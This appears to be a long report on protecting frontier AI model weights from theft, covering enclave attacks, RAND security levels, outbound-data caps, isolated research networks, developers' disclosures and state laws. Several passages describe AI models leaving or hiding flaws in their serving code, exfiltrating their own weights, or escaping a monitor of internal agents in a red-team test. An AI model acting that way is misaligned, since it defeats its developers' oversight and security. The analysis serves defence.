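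Flaws in software and firmware don't last as long as flaws in the memory encryption, because the maker can often issue an update and the key service can then reject machines that lack it. But updates take time. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, researchers reported Fabricked to AMD in August 2025, eight months before they made it public. A state that had already found the flaw could have used it throughout those months. A stolen root secret is worse than an ordinary flaw, because if a chip's attestation keys derive from it, an update may not make the chip's attestations trustworthy again.

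### When the approved program leaks the weights

Even perfect hardware would not stop the approved program from sending out weights. An attestation shows which program is running but doesn't prove that the program is free of bugs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a bug in how the program reads incoming data could expose the enclave's memory or let an attacker run code inside it.

Suppose a developer runs Kimi K3, whose weights take up 1.56 TB, in an enclave. The program that serves it has passed review, but a bug makes it answer certain faulty requests with 64 KB from its memory. If each reply contains a different piece of the weights, a thief needs about 24 million requests. At 1,000 requests a second, the theft takes less than seven hours. The hardware works as designed. The program's fingerprint matches one on the approved list, the key service releases the key, and the program itself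 decrypts the weights and sends them out.

An upload cap would still work. With a cap of 1 TB a day, of which the thief can use 5%, the same theft takes 31 days. Reviewers can also reduce the risk by keeping the program small, since every added software library may bring flaws. The design helps because a general program for loading models doesn't need to change with every new model.

Confidential computing can make a leak of model weights harder to spot. If answers leave the enclave already encrypted for the customer, a security team outside it can't tell text from weights. Text filters and the records needed to replay answers would then also have to be inside an enclave. A cap on outbound data works whether or not the data is encrypted, because it depends only on the number of bytes sent.

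A cap on outbound data can't protect the key to the weights, which is small enough to be sent out under any practical limit. A thief who has copied the encrypted file from ordinary storage can keep it and wait for a future flaw in the key service or a breakthrough in code-breaking. A developer that wants the benefit of both controls should therefore keep the encrypted copies behind the cap too, even though encryption makes it tempting to store them less carefully.

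### A cloud employee, a state and the model itself

Confidential computing helps most against a cloud employee who administers servers remotely. Such an employee may otherwise be able to read the weights directly from memory, but confidential computing means they need an unpatched flaw, a badly configured key service or an accomplice. The attacks on AMD in 2026 suggest that they may have time to wait for a flaw. If the cloud company's own key service holds the key that decrypts the weights, an employee who administers that service may not need to attack the enclave.

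A technician who works on the racks is more dangerous. De Meulemeester and colleagues name rogue technicians and contractors among the people who could install their device. The technician also needs control of the server's software, so a cloud company can gain some protection by never giving one person both physical access to a server and control of its software. That wouldn't help on a customer's premises, where the customer has both.

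Confidential computing mostly adds work for a state attacker. A state can use its stock of undisclosed flaws, tamper with equipment in transit, legally compel a cloud company to let its agents in, or attack the computers on which the developer builds the approved program. The equipment for the published attacks costs less than a laptop. But the state must still break something specific and perhaps send someone to the building, which carries more risk of discovery than reading memory with a stolen password. How much this helps depends more on guards and cameras than on the chip.

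A model that works as an agent for the developer, with administrator rights on the inference servers, is in much the same position as the remote employee. The enclave keeps it from reading the weights, including its own, but doesn't restrict what approved software inside the enclave does. If the developer lets a model write or review the program that serves it, the model could leave a flaw or fail to report one, and the flawed version would then get a valid fingerprint.

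The developer would also find it harder to monitor what happens inside an enclave. Enclaves switch off the tools that engineers use to inspect a running program, since an attacker could use the same tools to read the weights. Asad and Grunseid's standard tools for measuring GPU activity stopped working for this reason. Any monitoring of the model therefore has to be part of the approved program from the start or rely on what leaves the enclave.

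## Expert assessments and the proposed standard for state-proof security

Laboratory attacks show that a protection can fail, but not how likely a criminal group or an intelligence service is to get past it at a real company. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* estimates that likelihood by pooling specialists' judgements, and sets out what a developer would need to stop each kind of attacker.

### How RAND made its estimates

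RAND interviewed 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were six government security specialists, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialists in insider threats.

The list of 38 attacks came from these interviews and from published sources. RAND included an attack if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several of them knew of cases that had never become public. The experts then estimated how feasible the attacks were for different attackers, commented on draft scores and argued about them in workshops. The final scores approximate the middle of expert opinion, because some experts answered in ranges or in words. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the attacks.

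RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and defined a security level for each class. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions for protecting weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs: one person, several days, up to $1,000 | Encryption, access for relevant staff only, a log of who had access |
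| SL2 | Professional opportunists: one skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, keys in a management system, searches for stray copies |
| SL3 | Criminal groups: ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; also insiders | A few central stores, restricted ways of using the weights, approval by several people |
| SL4 | Ordinary state operations: 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Physically separate systems, hardware limits on outbound data, confidential computing |
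| SL5 | Top-priority state operations: 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network or special tamper-proof hardware, nobody ever alone with the system |

RAND put insiders in the same class as criminal groups because it judged that stopping either takes a similar investment. SL2 does not cover insiders, although they are among the biggest risks for a company at that level.

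The higher levels also require independent layers of defence: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts only if it is expected to hold after all the others have failed. An upload cap could qualify, but not if an intruder can switch it off from one of the servers it restricts.

### How the odds change from criminals to states

RAND scored each attack from 1 to 5, and each point stands for a range of 20 percentage points. These four attacks bear directly on the controls that protect weights:

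| Attack | Criminal group or insider | Ordinary state operation | Top-priority state operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a less protected copy of sensitive data | 40–60% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Bribing or persuading an employee | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Reaching a network that has no outside connection | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Breaking the physical protection of hardware | up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |

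Criminals can bribe an employee about as easily as an ordinary state operation can, so a rule that requires a second person's approval is useful against both. An isolated network holds up well against every attacker except a state that has made the target a top priority. Nine of the 38 attacks get the lowest score for all non-state attackers and a higher one for at least one class of state operation, although the report's text gives the number as eight. One of the nine is getting a trained agent hired, which is rated at most 20% for criminals and over 80% for a top-priority state operation. A state that places two agents might be able to supply both approvals that the rule requires.

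Each percentage is the chance that one operation succeeds at one useful step, not the chance of stealing a model. The assumed victim is an average technology company with only SL1 security, plus whatever defence the attack is aimed at. A well-protected developer should be harder to attack successfully. But attackers can try repeatedly, and three independent attempts with a 30% chance each give a 66% chance of at least one success. RAND says the leading states can run more than 100 ordinary operations a year.

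The scores also date from 2024. Researchers have since broken the memory protection of server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000, so the lowest score for criminals may now be too optimistic, at least if they have an accomplice who can reach the machine. RAND thought its scores might understate the threat. Many of the national security experts said the vast majority of advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. In its scoring, RAND mostly assumed a foreign state acting in secret. A developer has a harder task if its own government uses its powers against it.

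### Copies, people and interfaces

At SL3, RAND would not let researchers make their own copies of the weights. Several people, including a senior executive, would have to approve each copy of the full weights, and no more than 20 people should be able to make copies. The experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access. Some thought that weights could not be secure unless the developer cut that number to the low tens, and others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible.

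Two people must approve changes to sensitive code, and no one can bypass this rule. SL4 adds a waiting period, such as 24 hours. Without it, an attacker who controlled several employees' computers could propose a change and approve it overnight.

Even people with permission to use the weights should not be able to read them directly. RAND gives three options at SL3:

- Researchers use only functions that the security team has checked, such as one that takes in text and returns the model's answer. The check has to be thorough, because a function that returns a single weight can reveal the whole model if someone runs it often enough.
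- Researchers run any code they like on a protected system, but its total output stays below, for example, 1% of the size of the weights per year.
- Researchers work freely on an isolated computer in a room that no storage device may enter or leave.

Much existing software for debugging models and studying their inner workings fits none of these options, because it gives its users the full weights.

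For the second option, RAND suggests a quota of 1 GB a month for each approved researcher and a limit of perhaps 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would need 83 years to take a 1 TB model. An intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need 20 months, and in a year could take 60% of the model's size, compared with about 1% for the single researcher. RAND also advises developers to assume that a thief needs at most a tenth of the file, since 4-bit copies work well and part of a model may be dangerous on its own. On that assumption, the researcher would need about eight years and the intruder about two months. The quota therefore protects much better against individual insiders than against someone who has taken over the system.

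### Outbound data and confidential computing

SL4 extends the limit to every network connection of the protected system and enforces it in hardware. RAND suggests that the data leaving the system in a year should total no more than 5% of the size of the weights, but says the figure needs more research. For Kimi K3, the limit would be 78 GB. A public service that sends out 1 TB of answers a day would reach it in less than two hours. To stay within the limit, the service would have to spread its traffic over about 4,700 separate systems, each with its own copy of the weights.

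This helps explain why the experts had what RAND calls a heated debate about rate limits. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use. A limit of 5% a year would be very damaging to a busy public service, but a small research team that mostly needs summaries and test results could work within it much more easily.

At SL5, at most 50 GB may leave the isolated network each month by any route, including discs and paper, and several people must review and approve what leaves. That is 600 GB a year, which is more than 5% of any model smaller than 12 TB. The hardware limit from SL4 would still apply to network connections, so the looser 50 GB limit matters mainly for what people carry out.

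The experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the right next step. RAND makes it part of SL4 but adds conditions that products in 2024 did not meet, including resistance to physical attack. RAND also requires the protected area to run only audited and signed programs that can output nothing except the model's answers.

For serving models at SL5, RAND proposes keeping the weights permanently inside tamper-proof modules that can process queries and accept limited further training but cannot release the weights. Banks and certificate authorities already protect encryption keys in a similar way. RAND knew of no such module for AI models, and running a large model would require many of them, connected by fast links.

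RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not currently possible and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. Some of the preparations could take years. RAND avoided measures that depend on new scientific research, but many of those it listed still needed development.

Nobody has tested whether a company that follows the list for SL4 or SL5 would stop the attackers that level is meant to stop. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. For the top levels, their views ranged from the belief that SL3 measures would stop every attacker to the belief that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Any compromise between these views rests on judgment rather than measurement. The experts agreed even less about which measures contribute most to security.

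### The design in the SL5 Standard

RAND lists measures but doesn't show how a developer would fit them together in a working research network. Version 0.1 of the SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, proposes such a network and assumes an adversary in RAND's highest class. The aim is for a developer to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to move to SL5 within six months of deciding to. This first version covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

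About 100 people from AI companies, government and data-centre operators take part in the project's technical work. The acknowledgements list OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, but this does not mean they endorse the whole document.

The design places the weight enclaves, which are isolated zones for the most sensitive models, inside a larger air-gapped network that has no connection to outside networks. Researchers work and AI models run experiments in this outer zone. Each enclave is within a single facility.

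Suppose a model in an enclave designs an experiment. Its plan leaves the enclave through hardware that limits outbound data. In the outer zone, a less capable model turns the plan into code and runs it, and the results go back into the enclave. Any pieces of the weights hidden in the plan would still be inside the air-gapped network, and a thief would have to get them across a second boundary.

The outer network can span several sites. Its long-distance links pass through at least two encryption devices in series, made by different suppliers, so a flaw or hidden back door in one does not expose the traffic. Enclaves at different sites are not allowed a direct network link, so large transfers between them travel on encrypted physical media.

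All this equipment sits in rooms built to American standards for handling secret intelligence. The rooms have no windows or wireless devices and are shielded against stray radio signals. At least two people with the highest internal clearance must be present at all times.

The outbound limit works only if the weights are much larger than the data that legitimately has to leave. If they are not, the draft says that a developer needs other controls. The draft gives no figure for the limit and lists the threshold among its open questions.

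Suppose a developer wants a theft of Kimi K3's 1.56 TB file to take two years, even if the thief uses the enclave's entire daily allowance for outbound data. The allowance must then be 2.1 GB. If the developer expects the thief to first shrink the file to a quarter of its size, the allowance falls to about 0.5 GB.

### Building and testing a limit

The hardware can be simple. RAND suggests cables that cannot carry more than the permitted amount of data, and single-purpose circuits at the boundary that cannot run other programs. Developers would test the isolation with a program that tries to copy itself from inside to an internet address. A team would also start from the protected server and look for ways to get data out.

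In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) built and tested a bandwidth limit for a purpose other than preventing weight theft. Working for the technical governance team at MIRI, an American AI research institute, they studied how an inspector could confirm that a data centre is running models without training new ones. Machines constantly exchange gradients, the corrections that each one calculates for the weights, during training, but they exchange little data when they only answer users.

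The experiment used two connected machines with two GPUs each. A small program on each machine read the network counters and reported them to a database, which would raise an alarm if the five-minute average crossed a threshold. Training produced 1 to 3 GB of traffic per second, while text answers averaged about 10 KB and image generation peaked at about 700 KB. A threshold of 1 MB per second therefore separated training from normal use, except when a machine first loaded a model.

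They also tried to get around the limit with a training method that exchanges corrections only once every 500 steps. This cut the traffic from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, which would still take more than a day to send at 1 MB per second, for a model of just 8 billion parameters.

The same threshold would be far too loose to stop a theft, because at 1 MB per second an intruder could copy out all of Kimi K3 in 18 days. A defence against theft also has to track the total data sent out over months, as well as the average over five minutes. The prototype recorded running totals, but its counters depended on software on the machines it was monitoring, so an intruder who controlled those machines could falsify the totals. This is a good reason to follow the SL5 draft and enforce the limit in separate hardware at the boundary.

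The spike from loading a model would not matter for an enclave, because its cap applies only to outbound data.

### What isolation costs research

Limits on outbound data most hinder training one model at several sites. Sarbakysh and Moskvin calculate that the gradients for a model with 671 billion parameters take up 1.34 TB per training step, and a step may last about 10 seconds. Under a limit of 2.1 GB a day, sending the gradients for a single step would take nearly 21 months.

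A courier could carry them on one portable drive, so the delay is a bigger problem than the volume. With one delivery a day, the sites would compare results once every 8,640 steps, rather than once every 500 as in the MIRI experiment. Thiergart and colleagues suggest daily deliveries for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts, but they call the idea speculative and say that training across sites may be infeasible. A developer could instead train each model at one site, but that site would need all the chips and electricity for the training.

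The limit would also restrict AI use inside the company. The OpenAI employee whose AI use produced about 4 GB of output a day would have needed nearly twice the example allowance for the whole enclave. Thiergart and colleagues propose removing the model's reasoning before an answer leaves, summarising results, and moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave. If only a tenth of the output had to leave, the allowance would cover about five such employees. Compressing the text with topic adapters could raise that to about 60. A leading developer that wants thousands of agents to write code outside the enclave would need a looser limit or a much larger model.

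Moving more work into the enclave would slow some research. Because only approved code may run there, the draft bans interactive coding. A researcher studying a model's inner workings could not try an idea, look at the result and change a line a minute later. Researchers can still experiment quickly on less sensitive models outside the enclave.

The air gap slows work too. Agents cannot search the web, and outside data must stay in a separate area until it passes a check for content designed to manipulate AI models. According to the draft, even the best available checks do not reliably stop sophisticated attackers. The draft does not estimate how much all these rules would slow research.

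This network also has no paying customers. Thiergart and colleagues designed it for a company whose AI does most of its research, and they expect such a company to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access. A developer that wanted to sell access to the same model would need another way to protect the copies that serve the public, such as RAND's tamper-proof modules.

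### Know-how that fits in a conversation

An upload cap does little to protect know-how. At 2.1 GB a day, uploading a page of notes takes about an eighth of a second, and an employee can memorize an idea without uploading anything.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to RAND's report on weights, examines what such an employee could give away. It defines algorithmic insights as techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing that language models needed to reach a given level of performance. A thief with the insights but not the weights still has to train a model, but needs less computing to do it.

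The follow-up lists 44 ways to steal insights. Its experts rated recruiting insiders and exploiting weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. For weights, the earlier report gave an amateur's attempt at bribery the lowest score. The difference makes sense because an employee can accidentally reveal an insight while talking at a conference, but can't leak several terabytes of weights that way.

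Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore rely mainly on compartmentalising information so that few people and few computers hold all of it. At the two highest levels, this could mean separate facilities and limits on remote work, travel and communication. They expect these measures to disrupt daily work more than protecting weights does, because researchers have to talk to each other, whereas a developer can lock a file away.

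A developer may have good reason to choose a higher security level for its weights than for its insights. But stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them, so a cap on outbound data also gives those techniques a little protection.

### Who could build it

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, a co-author of both RAND reports, argues that the US government has to lead. Nevo writes that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states, and that the country is years away from having one. The proposal starts with small pilot sites that run models but do not train them, followed by full-scale data centres at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them in partnership with companies, as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

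Nevo doubts that companies would do this on their own. They bear only part of the harm if a foreign state steals or tampers with a model, and a company that spends heavily on security can fall behind rivals that spend less.

Thiergart and colleagues give companies more of the work, but they are unsure whether companies can manage alone. One of the main open questions in their draft is whether private employers can vet staff well enough to find a foreign agent. The draft also lets a company's own security chief certify a facility, but leaves open whether this gives real assurance. The strongest American encryption devices are available only to the government and its contractors. Current AI accelerators also fall short of the draft's requirements, and new security features for chips take years to develop.

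Companies could probably build much of the physical design themselves, including the enclaves, the limit on outbound data and the guarded rooms. The case for government help is strongest for vetting staff and knowing what a hostile intelligence service can do.

Nevo and the SL5 group both want to create the option of SL5 now and decide later whether to use it. Nevo says that this does not in itself slow AI progress. That is fair for developing the tools, but using them would hinder a company's training and research. Waiting is also risky because the models that most need an SL5 facility could arrive before the first such facility is ready. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated AI researchers by 2028.

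It would be hard to know whether a finished site had reached SL5. Nevo proposes that the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems every quarter, using undisclosed software flaws, break-ins and insiders' passwords. If they got the weights out, the site would have failed, but a failed attempt would be weaker evidence that the site was secure, because another state might know of flaws that the American agencies do not.

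## What developers' documents and the law say is in place

Outsiders learn about leading developers' defences mainly from the companies' own documents. Anthropic has published several descriptions of how it protects model weights, so readers can trace its limit on outbound data from May 2025 to the autumn of 2026.

### Anthropic's limit on outbound data

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its own tier of protection, which differs from RAND's SL3. The accompanying report, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), describes a selection from more than 100 new security controls. Many follow the practice of other security-conscious organisations. Anthropic singled out its "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls, which cap uploads, as more experimental.

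Anthropic listed three benefits of the limits. Building them had forced it to learn how data leaves its systems, which already helped it detect and respond to attacks. The limits were also helping it prepare for air-gapped networks, in case it ever had to move the weights onto them. Over time, it expected to lower the limits until even a thief who had broken into much of the company would find it very difficult to copy out the weights before someone noticed. These very low limits matter most for stopping a theft, but they were not yet in place when the report was published.

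The report doesn't state the size of the limit or estimate how long a theft would take. A cap of 1 TB a day and a cap of 10 GB a day would both fit the description. A thief using the whole allowance would need 2 days to send out a 2 TB file under the looser cap and 200 days under the tighter one.

In February 2026, Anthropic published its first risk report, which assesses the dangers of all its models together. An appendix lists ten notable security controls, starting with the egress limits. The description of the limits no longer includes the word "preliminary" or the aim of making undetected theft very difficult. Anthropic now says they make copying out "multi-terabyte model weights more time-consuming and detectable", which is true of almost any cap. The wording suggests that the weights take up at least 2 TB, which would make them larger than the 1.56 TB file of Kimi K3. The second risk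 report lists the same ten controls, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of it.

The clearest sign of progress is in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August. In early April, the company's security team concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, and Anthropic then moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Among the results, it reports that its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default and that fewer people and programs have standing access to systems containing weights.

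Blocking outbound connections by default limits where data can go, which makes it easier to cap how much leaves. If a cluster can reach any address on the internet, a thief has many routes to choose from, and the developer has to meter all of them. If it can reach only a few approved destinations, the thief has to use a connection to one of them, such as the one that carries answers to customers. That connection still needs a cap, and Anthropic has not said how large its cap is.

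Anthropic also planned in October 2024 to plant fake model weights as bait, according to an old entry on the update page for its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026). The 2025 report lists decoys among the measures in use. A thief who opens a decoy may reveal themselves before any real weights have left, which a cap on outbound data can't achieve alone.

### The attackers left out

ASL-3 is meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists, terrorists, corporate spies, and state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. It does not cover states that target Anthropic specifically, or about ten other groups with comparable resources. It also excludes "sophisticated insiders", which Anthropic defines broadly to include anyone who has persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access.

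The standard therefore covers only insiders who cannot request access to the weights. An engineer who needs a colleague's approval to access them is outside its scope, although the approval rule still hinders that engineer. RAND's SL3, by contrast, is supposed to stop insiders in general. Anthropic widened the exclusion on 14 May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3. Until then, its policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

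Anthropic's reason for leaving out the strongest attackers has also changed. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the voluntary policy behind ASL-3, justified the exclusion by saying that testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm. In February 2026, Anthropic's reason was that stopping them would take more investment in security than it had yet achieved. ai.rud.is reports that by August Anthropic was saying that no frontier developer could stop them.

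Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder. According to ai.rud.is's summary, the August report gives three causes. New computing capacity is coming online at suppliers whose security varies. Models are improving attackers' capabilities faster than defences are improving. And as Anthropic closes other ways of using its models without safeguards, for example by checking customers more strictly, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

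The variation among suppliers matters because Anthropic keeps its weights in several places. In February 2026 it offered Claude Opus 4.6 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as its own service, and government versions of Claude ran in Amazon's clouds for secret and top-secret work. Anthropic requires partners to have equivalent controls, including approval by several people and audit logs. A critic argues in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that weights can be no safer than the companies that host them.

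These defences were also designed with human thieves in mind. In its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic listed weight security among measures "not directly targeted" at the risk of the model itself acting against the company, though it thought these measures would make some of those actions harder. By the end of August it was treating "our own models hacking out of Anthropic systems" as a risk alongside theft. Access rules written for employees probably need to change more to address this risk than a limit on outbound data does, since an agent may hold permissions that nobody would give to one person.

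### Plans and recommendations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 for AI that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for AI that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

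For the weapons case, Anthropic itself plans protection at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses. For automated research, it plans ambitious security projects and comprehensive logs of its development work, and it would use AI to search those logs for signs of trouble. It says it cannot commit to the industry recommendations on its own, because if careful developers stopped to meet them and others did not, the least careful would determine the pace of development.

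This argument is stronger for pausing development than for guarding weights. One company's expensive defences achieve less if a state can steal an equally good model from a rival, but the company with the best model holds something the state can't get elsewhere, so its security matters whatever its rivals do. The policy partly reflects this. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

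The *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets out the practical work as public goals, not binding commitments. *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic's archive of earlier versions, describes two projects that the company considered in February 2026 but did not choose. One was a study of whether it could use confidential computing throughout a model's development. The other was a trial in which staff would reach models only through controlled interfaces, never through the raw weights. Confidential computing is also missing from Anthropic's list of ten notable controls. The company may still use it, but had apparently not settled whether full adoption was feasible. The proposed trial suggests that some staff still worked with raw weights, although Anthropic had planned in 2024 to give researchers tools that made this unnecessary.

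One of the two projects Anthropic chose was a small prototype of research under extreme security. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, but it was more optimistic in its October update. Anthropic (2026) reports that it had run work in prototype environments to see how much they reduced productivity, and that it planned to put inference systems into isolated environments soon. It had not concentrated on the physical security such environments would need, and it gave no figure for the lost productivity.

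The other project checks that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. A prototype now runs on Anthropic's live service, and the company signs all its internal token traffic. The signing has so far caught one rare and harmless glitch. Rinberg and colleagues proposed inference verification to catch weights hidden in answers, but Anthropic says its purpose is to catch someone who has altered or replaced the model. Such a check might still leave a thief some freedom to choose among the answers the right weights could give.

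The roadmap also has a list of security improvements, which the public version does not detail. Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of them by 1 July 2027. It also thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of leading research teams as soon as early 2027. If they do so that early, the models for which it recommends SL4 will arrive before that deadline. Anthropic has not claimed that completing the list would amount to SL4.

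### Other developers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework* serve a similar purpose. The table uses their 2025 versions, and later versions may differ because developers revise these documents often. Anthropic, for example, issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

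| Developer and version | Attacker or security level named | Commitment or aim |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Most non-state attackers; SL4 for more dangerous models | Plans to maintain ASL-3; recommends SL4 to the industry |
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Its own "High" standard, with no RAND level | Commits to security controls for models with High capability |
| Google DeepMind, version 3, September 2025 | RAND SL2 to SL4, depending on the capability | Recommends these levels for the whole field |
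| Meta, version 1.1, February 2025 | None | Commits to limiting access and preventing theft; for the most dangerous models, as far as is feasible and commercially practicable |
| xAI, August 2025 | A motivated non-state actor | Reports that sufficient protection is in place |

The companies also differ in how specifically they name controls. Anthropic names egress limits and two-party approval, and it monitors its internal AI agents. OpenAI listed egress controls, access controls and monitoring among its defences in a December 2025 post on cyber resilience. Google DeepMind indirectly includes a long list of measures by referring to RAND, whose SL4 includes confidential computing and hardware limits on outbound data. But Google DeepMind asks only for security "generally aligned" with a level, which leaves room to omit some of these measures.

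xAI's statement is the boldest in the table, because it describes a result and not an intention. It is also hard to check. A theft would show that it was wrong, but years without a known theft might only mean that nobody skilled had tried, or that nobody had noticed.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful general-purpose models and for the physical infrastructure they run on. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is one way for developers to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

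Under that chapter, a developer has to state which attackers its security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders and non-state outside groups. The code explicitly counts models among the insider threats, including self-exfiltration and sabotage by them, and calls for developers to test the sandboxes that confine them. For unreleased weights, it also lists confidential computing, where appropriate, and mentions output rate limits as a way to harden the interfaces that reach the weights. It sets no number for such a limit, and developers may use other measures that achieve the same objective.

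California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is less specific. A large developer must publish a framework, which has to include how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The law does not require a cap on outbound data, a second approver or any other particular control. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether the developer follows its own framework. This makes a vague framework legally safer than a precise one, and so gives developers a reason not to publish figures.

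SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovered a foreign government had copied its best model might therefore have nothing to report under that part of the definition until someone was hurt. The European code has no such condition and calls for a first report within five days of a serious security breach, including one in which a model copies out its own weights. In a June 2026 proposal for American legislation, Anthropic (2026) also counted any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. That would be a large improvement on SB 53, since a report of theft is most useful to defenders before anyone has misused the stolen copy.

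New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, as The Paypers explained in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect on the same day. It also requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, which no earlier state law did, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How much the audits reveal about weight security will depend on whether auditors test the controls or mainly compare a company's records with its framework.

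### What outsiders can check

Anthropic holds certificates under general security standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which require outside auditors. Such standards don't test how long a thief would need to send out several terabytes of weights. Anthropic also hires specialists to simulate attacks on its systems, but it published no results from them. It reported in 2025 that earlier audits of its ASL-3 design had led to important suggestions.

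Anthropic has good reasons to keep some things secret. The 2025 report mentions work on "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses", so exceptions existed, and a list of them would help thieves. In the August 2026 report, Anthropic withheld caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which six, according to ai.rud.is. It has also withheld descriptions of weaknesses in its monitoring so that future models do not find them through web searches or learn them in training. Anthropic acknowledged in April that its monitoring of its own models relies to a significant extent on this kind of secrecy.

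Secrecy about the size of the cap is harder to justify. Knowing a hardware cap doesn't let a thief send data faster, whereas a thief who knows an alarm threshold can avoid triggering the alarm by staying just below it. An intruder could probably measure the cap anyway. Publishing the exact figure might help a thief plan, but Anthropic could instead publish the minimum number of days it would take to send out the weights using the whole allowance. This would reveal neither the cap nor the size of the file.

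The main reason for outside audit is that a company can be wrong about its own controls. From May 2025 to April 2026, all the traffic from outside vendors who supplied human feedback on Anthropic's models ran without the filters that block help with biological weapons. According to ai.rud.is, this involved roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it still had and found no evidence of worrying misuse. The gap did not involve weights, but an overlooked exception could also cause an egress limit to fail without anyone noticing.

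Outsiders with access have found problems they could not have found from the published documents. A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. Anthropic reports that this exposed several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those it already knew about, and that the best of the attack strategies escaped the monitor almost every time. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which drew on non-public material, METR concluded that that section of the February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The review did not cover the security of weights.

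Anthropic's policy offers a way for outsiders to review security. An outside reviewer would receive a nearly complete version of a risk report and publish an opinion on its reasoning and on whether the redactions were justified. The policy requires this review if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and also omits information outsiders would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, can also request an outside review of all or part of any risk report, though that review may stay private. The reviewer may not reveal confidential details such as a model's size. A separate yearly review checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether they worked.

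Without such a review, readers have to rely on the company's candour. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi was pleasantly surprised by how many mistakes Anthropic disclosed in August, assuming it was not leaving out the worst. Its published admission that it cannot stop a determined state also counts in its favour, because a company trying only to look secure would have little reason to make it. But a company can disclose only the gaps it knows about. If an auditor tried to send a large dummy file out of the weights' environment and published how long it took before someone stopped the transfer, outsiders would learn more about the egress limit than from any of the documents so far.

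## Recorded leaks, insider cases and the two-person rule

Two-party control applies an old rule for bank vaults to model weights: nobody can open them alone. In its 2025 report, Anthropic describes how an employee gets access:

1. The employee logs in with a physical security key, a small device that has to be at the computer, so a stolen password is not enough.
2. The employee states why they need the weights.
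3. A second person approves the request when the employee makes it, not in advance.
4. The permission expires automatically after a limited time.

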